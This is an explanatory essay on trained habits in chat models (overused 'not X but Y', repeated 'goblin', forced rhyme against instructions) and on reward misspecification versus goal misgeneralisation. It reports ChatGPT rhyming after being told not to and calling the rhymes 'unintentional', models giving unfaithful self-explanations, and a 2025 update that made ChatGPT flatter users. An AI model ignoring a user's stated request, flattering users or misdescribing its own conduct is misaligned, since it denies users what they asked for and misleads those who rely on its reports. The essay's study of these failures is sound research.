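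| Adapter strength | Speeches | Promotional texts | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 (full) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

At a strength of 0.75, the figure of speech appeared in essays at the human rate but had disappeared from speeches. At 0.25, it became more common in promotional texts. No single strength suited every genre, although each combination of genre and strength was tested on only two prompts, with six texts per prompt.

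The human rates are also uncertain. When the author checked an early version of the Italian detector by hand, 82% of its detections in model-written text were correct, but only 17% of those in human text were, because there it mostly picked up ordinary uses of "but". If the later detector made similar mistakes, the targets of 12 and 14 are too high. The author did not measure whether any of these methods changed what the texts said.

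It makes sense to aim for a human rate of "not X but Y" instead of zero because the construction is often useful. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied its Mandarin equivalent in answers from five commercial models, which used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. They classified 307 uses by whether the context gave a reason to reject X and whether rejecting it told the reader anything new. For example, "the bottleneck is not the processor but the disk" is useful to someone who has just upgraded the processor and seen no improvement. If nobody has mentioned the processor, "the bottleneck is the disk" is enough.

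By this test, 45.9% of the models' uses were needed, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, and 1.3% were faulty. A ban would therefore remove nearly as many needed corrections as unnecessary ones. Among people's uses, 63.6% were needed, but that share comes from only 33 examples and could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 78%. A Claude model assigned the labels, and the researchers then audited them.

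A better fix would reward "not X, but Y" only where the contrast is needed, but current graders seem unable to make that distinction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred answers containing this phrasing to versions that kept only Y, and its preference was just as strong when the contrast was unnecessary. A GPT model's preference was weaker but equally insensitive to context. Three of five public reward models also usually scored "not X, but Y" above "Y, not X" when the contrast was unnecessary. A developer who used graders like these to decide which instances to keep would keep many unnecessary ones.

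Instructions can also describe the form a user wants instead of forbidding the one they don't. Chat models' Korean poems often read like prose broken into lines. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (Park, Yu and Kim, 2026) identified features that separate these poems from human ones and turned them into instructions, such as varying the length of lines and the way they end. Five experts ranked 40 sets of three poems, giving two points for first place and one for second. On average, each expert gave GPT-5.2's ordinary poems 26.2 points out of a possible 80, its guided poems 45.0 and human poems 48.8. The guided poems still followed standard spacing too closely. The prompts also included a human poem as a reference, which gave the model much more help than a one-line request would.

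### Finding the habit in the first place

All these repairs depend on somebody noticing the habit. OpenAI says that in its own case a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming, and only the repetition across many answers is a fault. Suppose "goblin" appears in one answer in 10,000, and an update raises its frequency by 175%, the increase OpenAI found after GPT-5.1. A person reading 100 answers from the new version has less than a 3% chance of seeing the word. The developer would need roughly 90,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with an ordinary significance test.

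Checking every word produces false positives. If a developer compared how two versions use 50,000 words, then at the usual 5% threshold, up to about 2,500 would appear to have changed because of chance alone. The developer would need a stricter threshold and then further comparisons to decide which of the remaining changes came from training.

OpenAI used such comparisons to narrow down the cause of ChatGPT's goblin habit. The goblins were concentrated in the Nerdy setting, which made a general internet fashion a less likely cause, since a fashion should have spread fairly evenly across ChatGPT. When OpenAI then looked for the reward responsible, it compared only answers to the same task. Comparing answers across tasks could have been misleading, because a request for a fantasy story might produce both more goblins and higher scores even if the reward didn't favour goblins.

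Comparing saved versions of a model can show when a habit begins to grow. Peng and colleagues gave the same 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 open models from five families. The "not X, but Y" construction was more common after SFT than in the base model in all five families, and even more common after DPO in the two families that had a DPO version. They also found that preferred answers were 14.7% more likely than rejected ones to contain the construction in Tülu 3's preference data, and 26.5% more likely in OLMo 2's.

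This is better evidence about the figure's origin than *Artificial Epanorthosis* could offer without a base model. But ten of the 12 open models used the figure less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for people and 2.4 to 8.7 for the commercial models. The open models were moving towards the habit, though most were still below the human rate, so something else may have driven the excess in the commercial ones.

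Outsiders usually cannot see a commercial model's earlier stages, but they can compare its output with human writing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes an industry study by Druck and colleagues, who compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles on matching topics by nine language models. They found thousands of short word sequences that the models overused. GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases, a broad group that includes "not just" and "rather than", about 12 times as often as people did.

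Counting word sequences can reveal phrases nobody thought to look for, while a detector built from chosen features finds only those features. Park and colleagues built a detector from five features of form and used it to identify poems by models it had not seen in training. It did very well on GPT-5.2, but an older detector based on punctuation and spacing did better on one Qwen model, which used commas in an unusual way.

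General measures of variety can also miss some losses of variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to track the randomness of the model's answers, its share of distinct phrases and the spread of its rewards, and to suspect collapse if all three fall together. This test might have missed the change in the Olmo 3 Think model, whose stories became more alike in meaning while their range of phrases grew.

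Forced rhyme should have been much easier to find than goblins, because a single answer is enough to show that the model broke the user's instruction. The failures would barely change average ratings, but a developer who thought to test for them would need very few prompts. If a chatbot rhymed against instructions half the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 requests for unrhymed poems would be about one in a million.

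## Why the habit looks like refusal and what it shows about reward and intent

Forced rhyme takes only a few test prompts to find, and people also ran into it in ordinary use. Shutta Crum, a poet and retired librarian, asked ChatGPT for a non-rhyming poem of 12 lines in her own style. According to the Ann Arbor Observer, the answer opened with couplets that rhymed "dance" with "glance" and "grace" with "chase". When Crum asked whether the poem rhymed, ChatGPT apologised for "unintentional instances of rhyming" and offered a revision, which replaced the first pair with "sway" and "play" and kept the second.

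Crum then asked whether all poems must rhyme, and ChatGPT said no. For her last attempt, she gave it one of her own poems as a model and added "DO NOT RHYME!" The new poem rhymed "hands" with "strands" and "true" with "drew".

Vice's *ChatGPT Is Pretty Bad At Poetry, According To Poets* describes a similar failure in 2023. The reporter asked the poet Walt Hunter what had inspired one of his poems and used his answer as a prompt. ChatGPT "insisted on rhyming, even when asked not to".

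To a user, the habit looks like refusal, and Branwen has used that word. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, he complains that researchers find that ChatGPT "refuses to write anything but rhyming poetry" and wrongly conclude that language models can't write any other kind. But some users got unrhymed poems by changing the request, which is hard to reconcile with refusal.

### Requests that sometimes worked

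In March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish reported that telling it not to rhyme had no lasting effect. He got around this by asking first for a list of words that did not rhyme, then for a poem that used each of them to end a line. This worked with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5. The list sets the line endings in advance, so the model doesn't have to choose them while writing the poem, when the end of the previous line makes a rhyme likely.

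Someone replied to Ladish that asking for "free verse" seemed to work. The phrase may be a better cue than a ban on rhyme because it names a kind of poem, and web pages that use it often include unrhymed examples. But it was not reliable, since GPT-4 rhymed in response to Branwen's pizza prompt, which contained the words "free verse".

Asking a question first may also have helped, as it did for the user who tested GPT-4 in February 2024 and described his trials in a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). When he began by simply requesting a non-rhyming poem instead, GPT-4 rhymed, and it kept rhyming after he pointed out the failure and asked again. In a third conversation, GPT-4 again rhymed at first. He then asked whether a rhyming poem would be a good response to a request for a non-rhyming one, and told it to answer only that question. It answered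 no, and its next poem did not rhyme.

Once the model has written "no", that answer becomes part of the text it is continuing, which might make an unrhymed poem more likely. Crum's exchange counts against this, because ChatGPT had just told her that poems need not rhyme. But she had asked about poems in general and may have used an older model.

All these reports use very small samples. If GPT-4 had complied half the time regardless of what the user asked beforehand, the February pattern of success, failure and success would still have occurred one time in eight. Ladish and the person who suggested "free verse" gave no counts. The workarounds are therefore weak evidence about which wording works best, but a single success is enough to show that GPT-4 could write an unrhymed poem.

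### Refusal, inability or default

In the ordinary sense, a model refuses when it declines the task. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories. Some cover requests a model should not carry out, such as help with a crime, and others cover requests it cannot carry out, for instance because it lacks the information.

Their opening definition includes any answer that does not fully follow the user's instructions, which would cover Crum's couplets. Their formal definition is narrower and requires the output itself to indicate a refusal, as judged by a vote of human annotators. It would exclude the couplets because ChatGPT never declined the request and instead apologised and tried again.

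A reader can identify an explicit refusal by checking whether the model declines the request in its answer. This test would miss a model trained to withhold something without saying so, but no developer is known to have a policy against free verse.

Inability takes more work to establish, because a model may fail only because the prompt was bad. Branwen's rule is that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Rewording the prompt counts as tuning. To test for inability, a researcher would try many wordings, draw many answers to each, and then fine-tune the model on a few examples. If all of these fail, inability is the likely explanation.

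A trained default is something a model usually does although it can do otherwise. Showing that an unwanted behaviour is a trained default requires evidence, first, that the model can avoid it under some other prompt or in some of its samples and, second, that it is more common than before the training in question. Heuser's comparison of Llama 3.1's base and chat models provides the second kind of evidence for rhyme.

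In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested for defaults on a larger scale. They looked for conventions in SFT examples and wrote instructions to break them, such as asking for code without comments, answers with deliberate spelling mistakes, or advice with no lists or paragraph breaks. The benchmark has 1,012 such questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and language models judge the answers.

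Asked for a detailed plan for a week's trip without lists or separate paragraphs, Claude Opus 4 wrote several paragraphs. It scored 47 out of 100 on formatting instructions of this kind in English, while GPT-5 scored 73 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model scored 16.

The researchers then sampled up to 32 answers to each question and kept the best. Four of the five models tested this way approached or passed an overall score of 90, and the researchers concluded that the tasks were within the models' abilities. That conclusion is fair, but the result is weak evidence that the models are reliable. If each answer had only a 7% chance of being right, the best of 32 would still be right about 90% of the time.

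The failures in *Inverse IFEval* resemble ChatGPT's, although its tasks did not include writing unrhymed poems. In both cases, the model does the task competently in the usual form and ignores the instruction to depart from it. Of the three possibilities, a trained default fits the evidence on rhyme best, at least for GPT-4. This explanation is less certain for GPT-3.5 because Ladish's method failed with it, but the model wrote 281 poems with no end rhymes for Walsh and colleagues, so it could at least produce unrhymed verse.

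### Why the apology explains little

The word "unintentional" in ChatGPT's apology to Crum is weak evidence that the rhymes slipped in by accident. A model produces its apology in a new computation that takes the earlier conversation as input. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this computation involves whatever drove the first answer. The model could produce a plausible explanation from the finished text alone. Crum's question was also a strong hint, since people seldom ask whether a poem rhymes when it doesn't.

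*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a self-report as introspection only if the model's internal states helped cause what the report says. A report that only imitates how people talk about themselves would not qualify. People often call their mistakes unintentional when they apologise, so a model trained on human writing could call its rhymes unintentional regardless of what caused them.

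Longer explanations are not necessarily better. When Ladish asked GPT-4 to show its work, he got what he called "bizarre justifications". Plausible explanations can mislead too. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites earlier research that found models' explanations sometimes systematically fail to describe the factors behind their decisions.

Two models can even learn the same task while only one describes it accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an open model on a set of preferences and saved it at different points in training. One saved version described its preferences faithfully and another did not. A user who saw only the descriptions could not have known which to trust.

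Training can improve a model's self-reports. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model trained to explain itself described its own behaviour better than its training target's, even though nobody had corrected its explanations as its behaviour drifted. There is no sign that the ChatGPT of 2023 had such training.

The apology supports Branwen's observation that ChatGPT could find the rhymes in its own poems, though Crum's hint weakens this evidence. To learn why it rhymed, researchers would have to compare versions of the model or examine its internal computation.

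### A wish that training missed

Branwen used the rhyming habit in a broader argument in the comments on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner wants to save his mother from a burning building, so he sets the pump to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, which satisfies the setting.

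Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything the wisher cares about. Forbidding explosions would not be enough, because the wisher's mother might then fall from a window. Each new prohibition leaves other outcomes the wisher would hate but did not think to exclude.

Many years later, a commenter using the name cubefox wrote that the essay had not aged well. InstructGPT and similar models seemed to do what people asked, in the sense people intended, without anyone having to spell out all of human morality. Branwen replied that such models were too weak to be a real test, and that they were not very well aligned either. His example was the poem. The argument runs roughly as follows:

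1. The request "write a non-rhyming poem" is short and unambiguous.
2. ChatGPT could explain rhyme and identify the rhyming words in its own poems.
3. Nobody at OpenAI wanted it to rhyme against instructions, and nobody defended the behaviour.
4. Branwen had flagged hundreds of failures to the company over the years.
5. The habit persisted anyway.

If training on ratings can fail to capture a wish this simple, he asked, why trust it with morality, where a similar mistake might be much harder to see?

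The pump resembles preference training more than the story suggests. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the pump resets time after 99% of coin flips that land heads and 1% of those that land tails, which changes the odds of tails from 1:1 to 99:1. Training to the optimum has the same effect as generating answers from the reference model and discarding each one with a probability that depends on its score. In the earlier worked example, where 60% of raters prefer rhyme and β is 0.1, this means keeping every rhymed poem and discarding about 98% of the unrhymed ones, although no rater asked for so strong a filter.

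The exploding building in the story is a bizarre outcome that the owner never considered. Another commenter objected that a pump on a mild setting would usually produce an ordinary rescue, because ordinary rescues are more common than explosions to begin with. The rhyming case differs from the story because a rhymed quatrain is about the most ordinary poem there is. Training went wrong without finding a strange loophole, since the familiar answer already scored well.

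Yudkowsky says that people misread his essay. His point was that human values contain a lot of information, perhaps many thousands of yes-or-no answers, and that all of it has to get into what the system aims for. He never claimed that an advanced AI would fail to understand what people want, which is a separate matter from what it aims for.

ChatGPT's habit illustrates the gap between knowing what a user wants and doing it, but not the difficulty of specifying a complex wish. The user had stated the wish in a few words. Training only had to teach the model that a form the user asks for should override the form raters usually like.

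Two of Branwen's premises are also uncertain. He came to think it possible that raters had penalised all unrhymed poetry. The hundreds of reports would have changed the model only if OpenAI had trained on them, and it is not known whether it did. The case still supports a more modest conclusion, that a company can train a chatbot that people generally prefer but that disobeys a simple, easily checked request for more than a year.

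Cubefox later conceded that models might have a strange tendency to rhyme when asked not to, even if they "knew" better, but still held that models mostly do what people want. Both points can be true, because the users Ouyang and colleagues had in mind wanted summaries and answers far more often than unrhymed poems.

### Was it a lack of skill?

One person in the thread thought Branwen had simply found a task that was too hard for ChatGPT. He compared it with a puzzle that asks for a 20-word sequence in which certain words appear twice or three times in a row. ChatGPT kept missing one of the constraints, though it could recognise a wrong answer. Perhaps it was also "smart enough to check an answer" about rhyme but not smart enough to write a poem that didn't rhyme.

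Branwen answered that the puzzle involves counting, which even capable models did badly at for other reasons. Unrhymed verse had been easy for GPT-3, and davinci-002 could still write it. The other commenter suggested that fine-tuning might have destroyed the ability. Branwen thought this stretched "unintelligence" to cover any failure, and would imply that GPT-4 was less intelligent than GPT-3. He thought the ability was still there, hidden by training that changes a model only superficially.

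In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) provide better evidence than one poem about pizza. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four versions given different kinds of further training, and asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model spread its answers fairly evenly. The trained versions favoured 7, and Meta's chat version gave it most of the time. Seven was already the base model's most common answer, so training seems to have exaggerated an existing tendency.

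When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, the trained models used the other numbers too, so they had not lost the ability to produce them. But their lists were still not properly random, because a random list of ten usually contains some repeats, most often three, while theirs most often had none.

The researchers also ran a small poetry contest with human judges. The base models wrote the most original poems, and training seemed to make poems more pleasant but less original. The contest did not measure rhyme, but its results fit Branwen's view that chat models write duller verse than their base models can.

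The objection still has some force. A person who could write free verse only after a friend had chosen the last word of every line would not seem very good at it. GPT-4 had the components of the skill but could not reliably use them when a user asked for free verse. Whether to call that a lack of skill is partly a matter of definition. The distinction matters in practice because a developer has to teach the model a missing skill, but may be able to fix a default just by changing what training rewards.

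### Later models and larger stakes

The habit also weakened, which could suggest it was a temporary fault of immature technology. Branwen saw ChatGPT comply more during 2024, and more capable models seem better at overcoming their defaults. In *Inverse IFEval*, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering scored 54 in English and 71 in Chinese, compared with 40 and 43 for the version that answers directly.

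Reasoning gives a model a chance to compare a planned answer with the request, which would also help with rhyme. But general skill at following instructions is not enough. Among the models compared, the version of Qwen3-235B that answers without reasoning first ranked fifth on ordinary instructions and fifteenth on instructions that break conventions.

Greater ability can also make a faulty objective more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them with a biased reward model. If its predictions improve but its reward model does not, it pursues the wrong goal more competently. Similarly, if training has taught a chatbot to prefer rhyme, making it more capable might only improve its rhymes.

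OpenAI has not said why ChatGPT improved. The company may have corrected the habit because people kept complaining. Rhyme was well suited to this kind of correction, since anyone could see the fault and nobody needed the old behaviour. If so, the improvement shows that a developer can correct a conspicuous habit once users report it. It is weaker evidence that developers will correct habits that users enjoy or don't notice.

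A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that findings about poetry apply to morality. Rhyme is harmless, and developers work much harder on dangerous requests, for which they give raters explicit instructions, than on verse forms. If ChatGPT was bad at free verse because few training examples rewarded it, we can infer little from that about how it behaves where there are many examples.

Branwen's implied reply is that values are harder to check than rhyme, so if ratings failed at the easy task, they are unlikely to succeed at the hard one. This overlooks how often a wish comes up in training. Even a wish that is easy to check can come up rarely, and the odds calculation suggests that rarity is what allows a general bonus to outweigh a specific instruction. By that reasoning, the values most at risk are those that matter in unusual situations or conflict with something raters nearly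 always like.

OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter users, is an example of the second kind. It affected ChatGPT's honesty as well as its style, so a gap between reward and intent can affect important behavior. We can't tell from the poems alone how often this happens or how serious the results would be. ChatGPT also did nothing to protect its rhymes beyond writing them, so its rhyming is a poor model for Yudkowsky's more alarming scenarios.

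### A mis-stated reward or a bad generalisation

Even if training failed to produce what the designers wanted, the reward may have been correct. Shah and colleagues distinguish between what the designers want, the objective they use in training, and what the system ends up doing. The reward can misstate what the designers want, or it can be correct while the model learns something else that earns just as much reward during training but turns out to be wrong later. Shah and colleagues call the second case goal misgeneralisation. They say a model has a "goal" if its behaviour looks like competent pursuit of that goal, whether or not the model has any inner desire for it.

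*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the standard example, a game in which a program earns a reward only for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, and the program learned to go to the end of the level. The reward was right, but the training levels never separated the two goals.

Shah and colleagues found a similar mistake in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten dialogues in which the model asked for two unknown values and then calculated an expression. All ten were correct, but none included an expression without unknowns. When Gopher was given one, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

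From the outside, the two faults can look the same, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. Preference training makes them even harder to separate because two models do the learning. The reward model generalises from the ratings, and the chat model then generalises from the reward. For ChatGPT's forced rhymes, there are three places to look:

| Where the fault lies | What someone with OpenAI's data would find |
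|---|---|
| Ratings | Raters preferred rhymed poems even when the prompt forbade rhyme |
| Reward model | Raters preferred the unrhymed poem, or never saw such a prompt, but the reward model scores the rhymed one higher |
| Chat model | The reward model scores the unrhymed poem higher, but the chat model rhymes anyway |

If the fault was in the ratings or the reward model, the chat model was learning from a mis-stated reward. The habit would be goal misgeneralisation in the usual sense only if the fault was in the chat model itself. More training would strengthen the habit if the reward was wrong, but if the reward was correct, training on more prompts that forbid rhyme would be enough to fix it.

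Shah and colleagues faced the same difficulty with InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model might have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then applied the habit to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so the raters may have preferred such answers. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent. Shah and colleagues did not settle the question.

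The evidence modestly favours a mis-stated reward as the cause of the rhyming habit, and the reward model is the most likely source. Raters would probably have noticed a poem that rhymed when the prompt banned rhyme, but such prompts were probably rare, so a bonus for rhyme learned from ordinary requests could easily have survived. Most of the public reward models that Peng and colleagues tested ignored context in a similar way with "not X, but Y".

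The habit's persistence is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, a program trained only in short games full of monsters, where collecting shields was useful. In longer games, it kept collecting them after the monsters were gone. Training on longer games fixed this without any change to the reward. ChatGPT kept rhyming through more than a year of updates, while users kept asking for unrhymed poems. If the reward had already favoured obedience, training on some of those requests should have helped quickly, though OpenAI may not have included any.

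This explanation does not easily account for the workarounds. If the reward model gave every rhymed poem the same bonus, asking for "free verse" should have failed as often as saying "don't rhyme". The reward model may have learned an exception for "free verse" because the phrase is better known, or training may have stopped before the bonus affected every kind of request. Asking for "free verse" may also have worked less often than it seemed to.

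The diagnosis would be different if the habit came from rhymed SFT examples. A cheerful quatrain is a good answer to "write a poem about the sea". If ChatGPT learned to rhyme from answers like that and carried the habit over to prompts that forbade it, the examples were correct and the model generalised badly, much as Gopher did. Both faults could also have occurred, with SFT establishing the habit and a faulty reward strengthening it. OpenAI could test the reward by using the reward model it had in 2023 to score a rhymed and an unrhymed poem for each of a few hundred prompts that forbid rhyme.
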